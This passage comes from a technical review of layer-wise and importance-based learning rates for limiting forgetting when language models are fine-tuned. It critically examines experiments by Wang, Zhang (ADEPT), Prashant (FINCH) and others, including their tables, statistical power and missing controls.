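Kenneweg and colleagues searched for learning rates on four ordered pairs of tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence and then deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. To merge the results into one set of rates for use on other tasks, they first took a weighted geometric mean of the rates from all the trials within each pair. Each trial counted 1.8 times as much as the next best, so the best trial had about 44% of the weight. They then took an unweighted geometric mean across the four pairs.

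| Task pairs | Learning rates | First task | Second task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the search | Standard (0.00002 everywhere) | 0.809 | 0.879 | 1.688 |
| Used in the search | Searched for each pair | 0.833 | 0.873 | 1.706 |
| Used in the search | Combined | 0.820 | 0.867 | 1.687 |
| Unseen | Standard (0.00002 everywhere) | 0.620 | 0.799 | 1.419 |
| Unseen | Combined | 0.678 | 0.767 | 1.445 |

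The searched rates raised first-task accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered second-task accuracy by 0.6 points. BERT averaged 0.886 on the same first tasks without further training, so the search recovered roughly a third of the first-task accuracy lost after training on the second task. These results may be somewhat inflated, because Kenneweg and colleagues describe only training and test data. If they scored the search trials on the test data, they selected the rates using the same examples that produced the final results.

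The combined rates are the better test, and their results are mixed. They produced no overall gain on the pairs used in the search. On unseen pairs, they raised scores by 5.8 points on the first task and lowered them by 3.2 on the second, an average gain of 1.3 points per task. Kenneweg and colleagues report an improvement of about 5%, which seems to count only the first task. They report no repeat runs to show how much results vary by chance.

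The combined rates were lowest in encoder layers 2 and 3 and highest in the new output layer. Early layers therefore got some protection, but the rates did not rise steadily with depth, as they would under depth-based decay. The average rate was also below the standard rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that a lower rate for the whole model can reduce forgetting by itself, but Kenneweg and colleagues did not test a uniformly lower rate. BERT learned the first task during fine-tuning, so their study doesn't show how well the searched rates preserve general abilities from pretraining.

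### Why search is expensive for large models

Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *A Hessian-informed hyperparameter optimization for differential learning rate*, point out that the compute needed for a grid search grows exponentially with the number of learning rates. Trying three values for each of ten rates would take 59,049 runs, and doing the same with a separate rate for each of 32 layers would take about 1.9 quadrillion.

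Bayesian optimization needs far fewer trials, but Prashant and colleagues note that the number of rates still grows with the model's depth and that each trial requires a full fine-tuning run. Full training of Qwen3-8B on ADEPT's medical text takes more than eight days, so 100 such trials in sequence would take more than two years. Searching on a smaller model takes less compute, but the best rates may not carry over because importance profiles differ between models. With importance scores, the only extra setting to search for is λ.

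Xu and colleagues avoid repeated runs by adjusting the rates during training. For each group of weights, they try four step sizes, measure the loss after each, and fit a curve to the results. The best rate for the group is then the curve's slope divided by its curvature. The method needs no extra gradients, but with 32 groups each adjustment takes 128 extra evaluations of the loss, so they adjust the rates only occasionally.

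The method measures loss only on the new task, so it speeds up new learning but does not account for forgetting. It would give a high rate to a layer that old abilities depend on if changing that layer helped the new task. Using the same approach to limit forgetting would also require measuring loss on the old abilities.

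## What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of importance-based learning rates on a language model. They adapted Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer spoken questions, then checked whether the models had become worse at answering typed ones.

Wang and colleagues used an existing design called LLaMA-Omni, which adds an encoder and an adaptor to a text model. The encoder turns audio into numerical features, and the adaptor converts those features into the kind of input that the text model receives for written tokens. The vocabulary and token table stay the same, so the model can still take typed questions. The first stage of training fine-tunes the text model to understand speech and reply in text. The second adds spoken replies but keeps the text model frozen. Wang and colleagues studied only the first stage because the second can't cause forgetting.

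Wang and colleagues used the opening exchanges from two public collections of spoken requests, VoiceAssistant-400K and Spoken-Alpaca-GPT4, as training data. At each model size, they trained one model with full fine-tuning, one with layer-wise learning rates (λ = 0.4) and one with LoRA. They kept the other settings from the original LLaMA-Omni recipe.

### The same questions, typed and spoken

The test used two sets of short factual questions, Llama Questions and Web Questions. Each model answered every question twice, once from text and once from speech, and always replied in text. Accuracy on the typed questions measures how much knowledge the model retained, and accuracy on the spoken ones measures how well it performs the new task. The design is useful because both scores cover the same facts.

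| Model | Training | Llama Questions, typed | Llama Questions, spoken | Web Questions, typed | Web Questions, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 74.0 | – | 44.5 | – |
| 1B | Full fine-tuning | 73.3 | 66.7 | 42.1 | 29.1 |
| 1B | Layer-wise rates | 73.7 | 68.3 | 43.8 | 30.2 |
| 1B | LoRA | 73.7 | 70.3 | 42.9 | 33.5 |
| 8B | None | 84.7 | – | 58.7 | – |
| 8B | Full fine-tuning | 80.0 | 72.0 | 55.7 | 38.7 |
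| 8B | Layer-wise rates | 81.3 | 73.3 | 57.6 | 39.6 |
| 8B | LoRA | 81.0 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 42.9 |

Layer-wise rates beat full fine-tuning in all eight comparisons, four with typed questions and four with spoken ones. The baseline was also respectable, since the fully fine-tuned 8B model in the table scored several points higher on the spoken questions than the original 8B LLaMA-Omni, whose published scores are 67.7 and 33.4.

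Full fine-tuning caused only mild forgetting here, between 0.7 and 4.7 points. The next table shows the share of that loss each of the other two methods avoided.

| Model and test | Typed accuracy lost in full fine-tuning | Recovered by layer-wise rates | Recovered by LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, Llama Questions | 0.7 points | 50% | 50% |
| 1B, Web Questions | 2.4 points | 71% | 33% |
| 8B, Llama Questions | 4.7 points | 29% | 21% |
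| 8B, Web Questions | 3.0 points | 63% | 33% |

These percentages make the method look more powerful than the raw scores do, since each divides one small difference by another.

### How many questions the gains amount to

For Llama Questions, Wang and colleagues link to the dataset *llama-questions*, which has 300 questions. All their scores on it match whole numbers of correct answers out of 300. The 1B model answered 222 typed questions correctly before fine-tuning, 220 after full fine-tuning and 221 with layer-wise rates, so the "50% recovered" in the table is a difference of one question.

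For the 8B model, the counts are 254, 240 and 244, so layer-wise rates saved 4 of the 14 lost answers. That difference could easily be luck. If the two fine-tuned models differed on only four questions, the same model would get all four right by luck alone one time in eight. They probably differed on many more, with each model getting some right that the other missed, which would make a net difference of four even weaker evidence.

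Web Questions is a better test because it is larger. *spoken-web-questions*, one public copy of the spoken version, is listed as having between 1,000 and 10,000 items. Suppose the test has 2,000 questions, and on 15% of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy would then be about 0.9 points, roughly half the 8B model's gain of 1.9 points on typed questions. With 1,000 questions, it would be 1.2 points, and the gain would be less convincing.

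This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of test questions. Scores can also vary between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seeds. Wang and colleagues report one run per method and size, so the eight comparisons come from two pairs of models, and one lucky run could improve all four scores for its size. No other study cited so far repeats the comparison.

They do report extra LoRA runs with thin matrices of different widths, which give some idea of how easily the scores move. These are the results for the 8B model, with the other two methods for comparison:

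| Training | Llama Questions, typed | Llama Questions, spoken | Web Questions, typed | Web Questions, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, width 8 | 81.3 | 74.7 | 56.3 | 41.7 |
| LoRA, width 16 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 42.9 |
| LoRA, width 24 | 79.3 | 75.3 | 54.7 | 40.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.0 | 72.0 | 55.7 | 38.7 |
| Layer-wise rates | 81.3 | 73.3 | 57.6 | 39.6 |

Increasing the width from 16 to 24 lowered typed accuracy on Web Questions by 2.0 points, slightly more than the gain from layer-wise rates over full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is overfitting or excessive disruption of the pretrained weights. They may be right, but if even half of the drop is ordinary variation between runs, the benefit of layer-wise rates is hard to tell from noise.

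The experiments also lack a sweep of λ and a control matched for average learning rate. The layer-wise run had a lower average learning rate than full fine-tuning, and that alone might account for its better scores.

### Why LoRA did better on speech

LoRA was clearly better for learning speech, beating layer-wise rates by 1.7 to 3.3 points on every spoken test, while its typed accuracy was at most 0.9 points lower. If we add typed and spoken accuracy, roughly as Joshi and colleagues add gain and retention, LoRA comes out ahead for both sizes and both sets of questions. Someone who cares mostly about typed questions might still choose layer-wise rates, but on these figures they would lose about three points on spoken Web Questions and gain less than one on typed ones.

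Wang and colleagues think that retaining text ability improves spoken answers, since layer-wise rates and LoRA both improved on full fine-tuning in both respects. This explanation doesn't fit the differences between the two methods well. On Web Questions, layer-wise rates raised the 8B model's typed accuracy by 1.9 points over full fine-tuning and its spoken accuracy by 0.9. LoRA raised typed accuracy by only 1.0 but spoken accuracy by 4.2. At width 24, LoRA retained less than full fine-tuning on both sets of typed questions but still beat it on both sets of spoken ones.

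Lost knowledge also can't explain most of the errors on spoken questions. After full fine-tuning, the 8B model correctly answered 55.7% of typed Web Questions and 38.7% of spoken ones. Both versions required the same facts, so the 17-point gap must come mainly from how the model handles speech. The gap was 18 points with layer-wise rates and about 14 with LoRA. With LoRA, the model seems to have made better use of the knowledge it still had.

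The paper attributes the weaker speech results of layer-wise rates to overly conservative updates. This is a plausible reason for their doing worse than LoRA, but full fine-tuning was less conservative than either and had the lowest spoken accuracy of the three. Slowing some layers did not visibly harm new learning in this experiment. The base learning rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning, in which case slowing any layers could have helped.

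### The before-and-after importance profiles

Wang and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the shift in text importance after full fine-tuning. With layer-wise learning rates or LoRA, the importance profile stayed close to that of the original model, which they take as confirmation that both methods work by preventing the shift.

The profiles are consistent with that account, but they would look much the same if it were wrong. Any method that changes the model less will tend to keep both its importance profile and its answers closer to the original, and a lower learning rate for the whole network would probably do this too. Wang and colleagues compare the profiles by eye in a chart and report no measure of similarity, so their results don't show whether a smaller shift in the profile goes with less forgetting across many runs.

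It would be more informative to intervene on the fully fine-tuned model by restoring the pretrained weights in the layers whose importance shifted most, then checking whether typed accuracy recovers more than it does after restoring the same number of other layers. If it didn't, the shift would be a side effect of fine-tuning and not the cause of the forgetting.

Wang and colleagues explain LoRA's success using another pattern, which they call rank clustering. In heatmaps of the weight matrices, the most important weights cluster along certain rows and columns. LoRA's changes to the weights also clustered this way, more clearly than the changes from layer-wise rates. The researchers conclude that LoRA matches the structure in which the model stores its knowledge of language.

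But LoRA's changes would form rows and columns regardless of what the model had learned. In the simplest case, where the thin matrices are one number wide, the change to each weight is one number for its row times another for its column. A large number for a row therefore makes the whole row stand out, and the same is true for columns. At widths of 8 or 16, the pattern is less strict but still likely. It would support the explanation only if LoRA's rows and columns were related to the important ones in some particular way, which Wang and colleagues don't measure.

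### ADEPT's results

Zhang and colleagues provide more data, from four models and two subjects, but their method, ADEPT, combines importance-based learning rates with other changes. It freezes the original layers, inserts copies of the least important ones, and trains only the copies, which make up about 15% of the weights. The copies' output matrices start at zero, so the enlarged model initially behaves exactly like the original.

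The experiments trained models on about 16 billion tokens of medical text or 15 billion tokens of mathematics, with three passes over the data. Most runs copied four layers, but the medical runs on Llama 3 8B copied eight because that model started with little ability in Chinese.

The next table covers the medical runs. The general score is the average of MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU. The medical score is the average of three medical exams, one in English and two in Chinese. LLaMA-Pro is an earlier method that also trains inserted copies of layers and freezes the originals. It spaces the copies evenly and gives them all the same learning rate.

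| Model | Score | Original | Full training | LLaMA-Pro | ADEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | General | 64.7 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Medical | 60.4 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | General | 75.6 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Medical | 74.7 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | General | 79.5 | 76.4 | 79.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Medical | 78.1 | 80.1 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
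| Llama 3 8B | General | 58.1 | 55.3 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Medical | 46.9 | 62.5 | 53.7 | 63.3 |

ADEPT looks strong as a complete method. It had the best medical score in every case, and its general score never fell more than 0.1 points below the original model's. Zhang and colleagues also compared each trained model's token predictions with the original's. They classed 2.18% of tokens as shifted after medical training with ADEPT, compared with 5.61% after full training, and those shifted under ADEPT were largely medical terms.

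The full-training baseline seems unusually weak. Full training on billions of tokens of medical text made the two smallest Qwen models slightly worse at medical exams. Full training on mathematics lowered their accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 57.6% to 51.9% and from 69.1% to 61.0%, while ADEPT raised it to 70.5% and 76.2%. All the methods used the same peak learning rate, which may have suited the inserted layers but been too high for the whole network. Tuning the rate for full training would probably have reduced forgetting and improved learning.

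LLaMA-Pro is the more useful comparison for retention because it freezes the original layers without measuring importance. It avoided 42% of the loss in general performance that full training caused in the smallest model, and 75% to 88% in the other three. So much of ADEPT's retention probably comes from leaving the original weights unchanged.

Freezing the original layers doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its pretrained knowledge. Any newly inserted layers change the numbers that later layers receive, so old answers can still change. *SCALE* (2026) reports severe forgetting when models gained extra layers and then learned invented biographies.

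The retention test may also overstate how well ADEPT preserves knowledge. Zhang and colleagues scored importance on practice questions from MMLU and CMMLU, then measured retention on test questions from the same two exams. The test questions were different, but they had the same format and range of subjects as the questions used to choose ADEPT's layers and learning rates. A general test unrelated to the practice questions would have been more convincing.

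### Taking ADEPT apart

An ablation removes one component of a method at a time to see what each contributes. For Qwen3 1.7B, Zhang and colleagues report:

| Version | MMLU | CMMLU | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.57 | 66.86 | 48.39 | 63.67 |
| ADEPT | 62.80 | 66.89 | 50.75 | 65.43 |
| Least important layers copied, one rate | 61.56 | 64.33 | 49.23 | 64.36 |
| Evenly spaced layers copied, one rate | 59.80 | 65.51 | 50.43 | 63.54 |
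| ADEPT's rates, no copied layers | 57.31 | 59.68 | 47.29 | 57.60 |

The second and third rows differ only in the learning rates, so comparing them provides the paper's best evidence for importance-based rates. Giving each part its own rate added 1.2 points on MMLU, 2.6 on CMMLU, and between 1 and 2 on the two medical exams shown.

For Llama 3 8B, the same change added about 10 points on each of the two Chinese medical exams. That is a surprisingly large gain in new learning for a rule meant to protect existing knowledge. If the experiments followed ADEPT's printed algorithm, which omits a rescaling step, the runs with separate rates may have learned more medicine because nearly every part trained at about twice the base rate. But faster training would not normally improve retention, so it is a less plausible explanation for the smaller model's gains on MMLU and CMMLU.

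The last row should be the most relevant to layer-wise scaling, because it applies importance-based rates to the model's original layers. However, it is identical to the LoRA row in the paper's main results, to two decimal places on all five exams. Two different methods are very unlikely to produce the same scores, so one row is almost certainly a copying error. The paper uses this row to argue that copying layers is the most important part of ADEPT, so it has no reliable figures to support that argument for Qwen3 1.7B.

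The corresponding Llama 3 8B results, which don't duplicate the LoRA row, are discouraging. Training only the original layers that seemed least important, with ADEPT's lower rates for their most important parts, reduced MMLU from 65.3 to about 57.8. That was slightly worse than training every layer at one rate, which left it at 59.2. Complete ADEPT left it at 65.2.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that general and medical knowledge are too mixed together in the original weights for learning rates to separate them. To test this, they fed 500 general and 500 medical texts to several models and compared the activations (the numbers a layer produces) in the least important layer. The two distributions overlapped heavily in the original model, and still did after the layer was trained with importance-based rates. In a trained copy of the layer, they were clearly separate. This fits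 the fall in MMLU scores, though separate distributions don't prove that the knowledge is separate.

If this explanation is right, it is a problem for any method that slows original layers without adding new ones. But it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' version, which never raises a layer's learning rate above the base rate. ADEPT's rule can double the rate of an unimportant part, so the Llama run may have damaged the original layers by updating them too fast.

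### Which old abilities were tested

The speech experiment tested only one original ability, answering short factual questions. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that speech training weakens reasoning and instruction following, but they tested neither. A test this narrow can miss serious losses. For example, the meal models in the first section had almost stopped replying in other languages, which factual questions in English would not have revealed.

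Zhang and colleagues used broader exams, MMLU and CMMLU, but an easier kind of answer. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice, so the model didn't have to write anything. Song and colleagues found that this way of testing hides the role of the middle and late layers, which matter more when a model has to write its answer. ADEPT inserts its copies among the late layers, where such a test is least sensitive.

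Another speech study better shows how far factual questions can mislead. In *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025) taught an 11-billion-weight Llama model to transcribe speech, then to produce it, then to answer spoken questions aloud. They used LoRA for most of the model and fully trained a few parts, with no importance-based learning rates. They tested the model on three sets of factual questions and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. The scores below are all for typed input. Replay means mixing a small sample of earlier data into each stage of training.

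| Test | Original | After speech training | With replay | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Questions | 70.0 | 14.3 | 66.3 | 93% |
| Web Questions | 61.5 | 3.6 | 55.2 | 89% |
| Trivia questions | 78.9 | 6.0 | 66.4 | 83% |
| IFEval, all instructions in a prompt | 67.1 | 9.2 | 47.5 | 66% |

Replay nearly eliminated forgetting as measured by Llama Questions, but the model still failed to follow all the instructions in more than half of the IFEval prompts, compared with a third before speech training. Wang and colleagues' scores on Llama Questions and Web Questions don't show whether layer-wise rates would protect instruction following better or worse than replay did.

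The damage in this study was also far greater. Hsiao and colleagues added speech tokens to the model's vocabulary, and the sharpest losses came when they trained it to produce speech. Accuracy on typed Web Questions fell by 58 points, compared with 3 points in Wang and colleagues' 8B model. A rule that slows the most important layer by 40% still trains every layer at 60% of the base rate or more, so it may help with a small loss but make little difference to one this large.

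Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested safety behaviour, such as whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues could not have measured a loss of refusals because they used base models, which have not yet had the later training that normally teaches models to refuse. A test on a chat assistant would need to compare refusals before and after fine-tuning, and the probe data would need to include harmful requests. If the probe data contained only factual questions, the method would not measure how much a layer contributes to refusals, so it could leave an important layer for refusals at the full learning rate.

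## Allocation across layers or a lower average rate

Wang and colleagues' formula never gives a layer a multiplier above 1, so it lowers the model's average learning rate as well as slowing the important layers relative to the others. In the four-layer worked example, the average falls by 16%. Using a single lower rate for all layers can also reduce forgetting. If the lower average explains the better retention, this simpler method could give the same result without importance scores.

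Neither the speech experiment nor the search for BERT's learning rates included a run with a uniformly lower rate, so neither can show whether its results came from how the rates were allocated across layers or from a lower average rate.

### What a lower uniform rate does

In the two-weight example, equal rates always take both weights to (0.5, 0.5) if training runs to the end, and a lower base rate only makes training take longer. Real language models behave differently. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion weights each on assistant conversations, using a range of learning rates. Every run lost some accuracy on six sets of general multiple-choice questions, but at the same training loss, runs with higher rates had lost more.

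The researchers also measured how far the models' internal representations had rotated away from those of the pretrained model. Higher learning rates caused more rotation at the same training loss, and most of the difference arose early in training. To find out why, they looked at intermediate points along each of the first 100 update steps. Rotation grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved along a step, while the loss fell by less and less. A larger step therefore reduces the loss less per unit of rotation.

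Small steps must also help because training recomputes the gradient after each one and can change direction. Without those changes of direction, many small steps would end at the same point as one large step. A toy network in the same paper shows that the learning rate can affect where training ends. The network has 100 features, and the strength of each is the product of two trained numbers. Pretraining used features 23 to 66, and the new task needed features 0 to 45. Both small and large steps fitted the new data almost perfectly, but large steps erased much more of features 46 to 66, which only the old task used.

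These results measure training loss, so they don't show that the slower runs did equally well on new examples. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They fine-tuned three models on about 10,000 medical calculations with worked reasoning, such as computing a patient's stroke-risk score from a short note. The general score in the table averages tests of instruction following, grade-school maths and programming. All scores are percentages.

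| Model | New task, rate 0.000005 | New task, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.6 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.8 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.1 | 55.9 | 26.6 | 67.3 |
| Average | 55.8 | 53.4 | 38.1 | 69.2 |

Cutting the learning rate to a fifth raised the general score by 31 points and lowered the medical score by only 2.4. No result for layer-wise rates comes close to this, although fine-tuning in the speech experiment did far less damage to begin with.

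A fivefold cut is also much larger than the 16% cut in the worked example. If equal proportional cuts in the rate gave equal benefits, a 16% cut would give about a tenth of the fivefold cut's benefit, or 3 points here. In the speech experiment, layer-wise rates avoided between 29% and 71% of the forgetting, which, taken at face value, is more than such a small cut in the average rate would explain. The comparison is very rough, because the tasks differ, the speech gains are close to the noise, and Wang and colleagues don't report their average multiplier.

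The best rate also depends on what the training examples contain. On a second task, classifying how well a product matches a shopping search, the higher rate did about as well as the lower one when the models learned only the label, but worse when the examples also included written reasoning. Lin, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, since each can cause a large update.

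### Where the benefit runs out

Lin, Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on forgetting for a given improvement on the new task. In simplified form it is

forgetting ≤ a × improvement + b × improvement² × step size

The constants a and b depend on the model and data. A lower learning rate shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so the bound never falls to zero. Prashant and colleagues object that the derivation introduces an approximation error at every step. A lower rate makes each error smaller but requires more steps, so the total error may not fall.

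In the English-to-Spanish experiments by Marek and colleagues, which used models with only 6 million weights, lowering the learning rate below a certain point no longer reduced forgetting and only made training longer. This happens because very small steps all follow nearly the same continuous path through the space of possible weights, and the rate only sets the speed along it.

Layer-wise multipliers change the path that training takes because they change how far the layers move relative to one another, so they could still help once lowering a uniform rate no longer does. Nobody has shown that they do, and it isn't clear how low the uniform rate would have to be to reach that point in a model a thousand times larger.

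Some evidence suggests that retention depends on more than the learning rate. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on satellite photographs and measured how much of its accuracy on everyday objects survived. Full fine-tuning retained 55.0% of that accuracy at the lowest of four learning rates and 3.7% at the highest. At the settings chosen for accuracy on satellite photographs, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% on the new task and retained 41.2%, while LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, reached 95.2% and retained 86.4%. LoRA therefore retained more than full fine-tuning did even at the lowest rate tested.

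Four rates may be too few to settle the matter, however. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA over a grid of learning rates and many saved checkpoints. When they ran each method at the rate that gave the best new-task performance, LoRA generally forgot less. But across all the rates, for every LoRA checkpoint of their small GPT-2 models, some fully fine-tuned checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. The result also held for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model fine-tuned on maths. A method that seems to protect old abilities at one learning rate may therefore lose its advantage when the alternative uses a suitable rate.

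### The cost of a small rate, and FINCH

Prashant and colleagues argue that a low fixed rate can cost too much new learning. Their alternative, FINCH, keeps one rate for all layers but varies it during training according to the current loss:

rate = base rate ÷ √(recent average loss)

The recent average gives the latest batch a weight of 10% and the previous average a weight of 90%, so one unusual batch can't change the rate abruptly. A cap of 0.00005 stops the rate from growing without limit as the loss approaches zero. With a base rate of 0.00001, a loss of 4 gives a rate of 0.000005, a loss of 1 gives 0.00001, a loss of 0.25 gives 0.00002, and a loss of 0.04 gives the cap. Training therefore starts slowly, while the new material is unfamiliar, and speeds up as the model learns it.

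The formula comes from a bound on the forgetting that a single step can cause:

forgetting in one step ≤ C₁ × rate × √loss + C₂ × rate² × loss

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The square root appears because the size of the new loss's gradient is at most a constant times the square root of that loss. Making the rate inversely proportional to that square root keeps the whole bound the same at every step. With a fixed rate, the bound is highest at the start, when the loss is high.

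The next table gives new-task scores, followed in brackets by the average change on four general tests. The tasks covered facts about invented authors, chemistry questions, and following instructions in Galician. The Galician score is a win rate against the original model, judged by another language model, so the original scores 50 by definition.

| Task and model | Before | Standard rate | Small fixed rate | FINCH |
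|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, Qwen3 4B | 53.5 | 83.5 (−9.6) | 65.8 (−1.5) | 83.3 (+0.1) |
| Facts, Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 83.3 (−9.0) | 69.5 (−1.4) | 84.3 (−1.2) |
| Chemistry, Qwen3 4B | 29.2 | 62.5 (−10.9) | 56.7 (+0.6) | 65.0 (−1.6) |
| Chemistry, Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 55.8 (−9.6) | 51.7 (−0.1) | 56.7 (+1.7) |
| Galician, Qwen3 4B | 50.0 | 89.0 (−14.3) | 77.5 (−0.7) | 90.0 (−2.4) |
| Galician, Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 97.0 (−8.5) | 94.0 (−1.8) | 98.5 (−0.5) |

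Across the six rows combined, FINCH avoided 93% of the forgetting that the standard rate caused, and the small fixed rate avoided 92%. But FINCH kept practically all of the standard run's improvement on the new material, while the small rate kept between 41% and 94% of it. The small rate kept the least on the invented facts, which the models could not have known beforehand.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the small rate. Prashant and colleagues picked the largest rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points on their validation tests, so low forgetting was guaranteed and new learning was whatever that rate achieved. They also limited the runs to five passes through the data. Since Marek and colleagues found that low rates need many more steps to reach the same loss, some of the small-rate runs may have stopped too soon. A run that needs twenty passes may still be impractical, but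 that would be because of the compute it requires rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

The theory behind FINCH assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which largely cancels the size of the gradient. In a separate test, when Prashant and colleagues capped the gradient at a hundredth of its usual maximum size in Qwen3 4B, average forgetting on the facts task fell only from 9.6 to 8.3 points. FINCH may instead work because it keeps the learning rate low at the start. That would fit with *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, which found that the rate has most of its effect on the model's representations early in training. Testing a schedule that rises in the same way regardless of the loss would show whether the loss matters.

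FINCH is a stronger baseline for layer-wise rates than a low fixed rate. It greatly reduced forgetting with almost no loss in new learning, without measuring which layers matter. An importance-based scheme that beats ordinary fine-tuning might therefore still do worse than a uniform rate with better timing. The two approaches could also be combined by multiplying FINCH's current rate by each layer's multiplier.

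### Separating the two effects in image networks

Vysyaraju and colleagues separated the effect of allocation from that of the average rate most carefully, but they used image networks trained from scratch. Most of their 38 schemes divided a network by depth into two to six groups of weights. As in Wang and colleagues' formula, no group had a multiplier above 1. They compared a scheme with a uniform control at the full base rate and with a control matched to the scheme's average rate, in which each group counted in proportion to its number of weights.

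Comparing the two controls shows the effect of the lower average learning rate, while comparing the layer-wise scheme with the rate-matched control shows the added effect of varying the rate across layers.

Lowering the average learning rate hurt when the base rate was already low and often helped when it was too high. After ten passes through the data at a base rate of 0.01, the rate-matched control did worse than the uniform control in all six networks, by 2.9 points on average. At a base rate of 0.1, it did better in four of the six, with an average gain of 1.8 points.

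The researchers also asked whether the ordinary average is the right summary of a set of multipliers. They ran 738 short comparisons, each lasting one pass through the data, and fitted a power mean:

effective rate = (sum of w × mᵖ)^(1/p)

Here m is a group's multiplier and w is its share of the weights. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. A smaller p makes the slowest groups count for more. The best fit was p = 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.50. It explained 42.6% of the variation in results within each network, compared with 36.4% for the ordinary average. For four layers of equal size, the two summaries compare as follows:

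| Multipliers | Ordinary average | Power mean, p = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.85, 0.6, 0.9 (λ = 0.4) | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 1, 0.625, 0, 0.75 (λ = 1) | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 1, 1, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

At the λ of 0.4 that Wang and colleagues used, the choice of average makes almost no difference. The two averages differ more with stronger slowing, but the gaps in the table were calculated from the fitted formula, not measured. In the experiments, schemes whose slowest group had a multiplier of 0.1 or more did slightly better than the ordinary average predicted, by between 0.65 and 1.6 points on average. Schemes that nearly froze a group did worse than it predicted, so a control matched on the ordinary average could learn faster than those schemes.

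Thirteen of the 38 schemes gave some group a multiplier of 0.01 or less. These schemes fell about 1.2 points short of what the power mean predicts, which is the loss mentioned earlier. They fell 2.8 points short of what the ordinary average predicts, so more than half of that shortfall came from using the wrong average. The rest behaved like a threshold effect, since multipliers as low as 0.00001 did no worse than 0.01. The threshold lies somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, but it can't be located more precisely because no scheme used a multiplier in that range. In Wang and colleagues' formula, only a λ of at least 0.99 would produce a multiplier of 0.01 or less.

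Once the ordinary average was equal, allocation usually helped in the ten-pass runs. The layer-wise scheme beat the rate-matched control in 10 of 12 comparisons, with a median lead of 0.85 points. Longer runs of two networks gave opposite results:

| Network | Lead after 10 passes | Lead after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | +4.9 | +6.4 |
| GoogLeNet | +0.7 | −0.9 |

All four differences were statistically significant over five seeds. The ConvNeXt result shows that allocation can have a large effect of its own that doesn't fade as training goes on. But each network was tested with only one scheme, and the two schemes differed, so the results can't show which kinds of network benefit or which kinds of allocation help.

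Tuning the uniform rate removed the gains. After 100 passes, the layer-wise schemes trailed the tuned controls by 0.2 points on GoogLeNet, 0.5 on a third network, DenseNet, and 2.4 on ConvNeXt. The first two gaps count as ties under the 1.53-point margin that Vysyaraju and colleagues set in advance. On ConvNeXt, the scheme beat the rate-matched control by 6.4 points but trailed the tuned one, because the matched rate was a poor choice for that network. The tuned ConvNeXt control also switched to the AdamW optimizer, so the learning rate may not account for the whole reversal.

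These networks had no earlier abilities to lose, so the study provides no direct evidence about forgetting. It also grouped layers by position and used no importance scores. A lower average rate could have a different effect in fine-tuning, where changing the weights more slowly can preserve earlier abilities. The method of comparison still applies, as does the warning that an untuned base rate can determine the result.

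### The missing experiment

The controls recommended earlier for checking a chosen λ would also make a decisive test on a language model. In the four-layer example, the runs would look like this:

| Run | Multipliers | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-based rates | 1, 0.85, 0.6, 0.9 | Tuned for this scheme |
| Tuned uniform rate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Tuned for this scheme |
| Rate-matched control | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | Same as the importance-based run |
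| Shuffled multipliers | 0.9, 0.6, 0.85, 1, and other random orders | Same as the importance-based run |

If the importance-based run retains no more pretrained knowledge than the rate-matched control, the lower average rate explains its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. If it beats that control but only ties with the shuffled runs, uneven rates help but the importance scores contribute nothing. If it also beats the shuffled runs, the choice of which layers to slow matters. Even then, the scheme is worth using only if it beats the tuned uniform rate.

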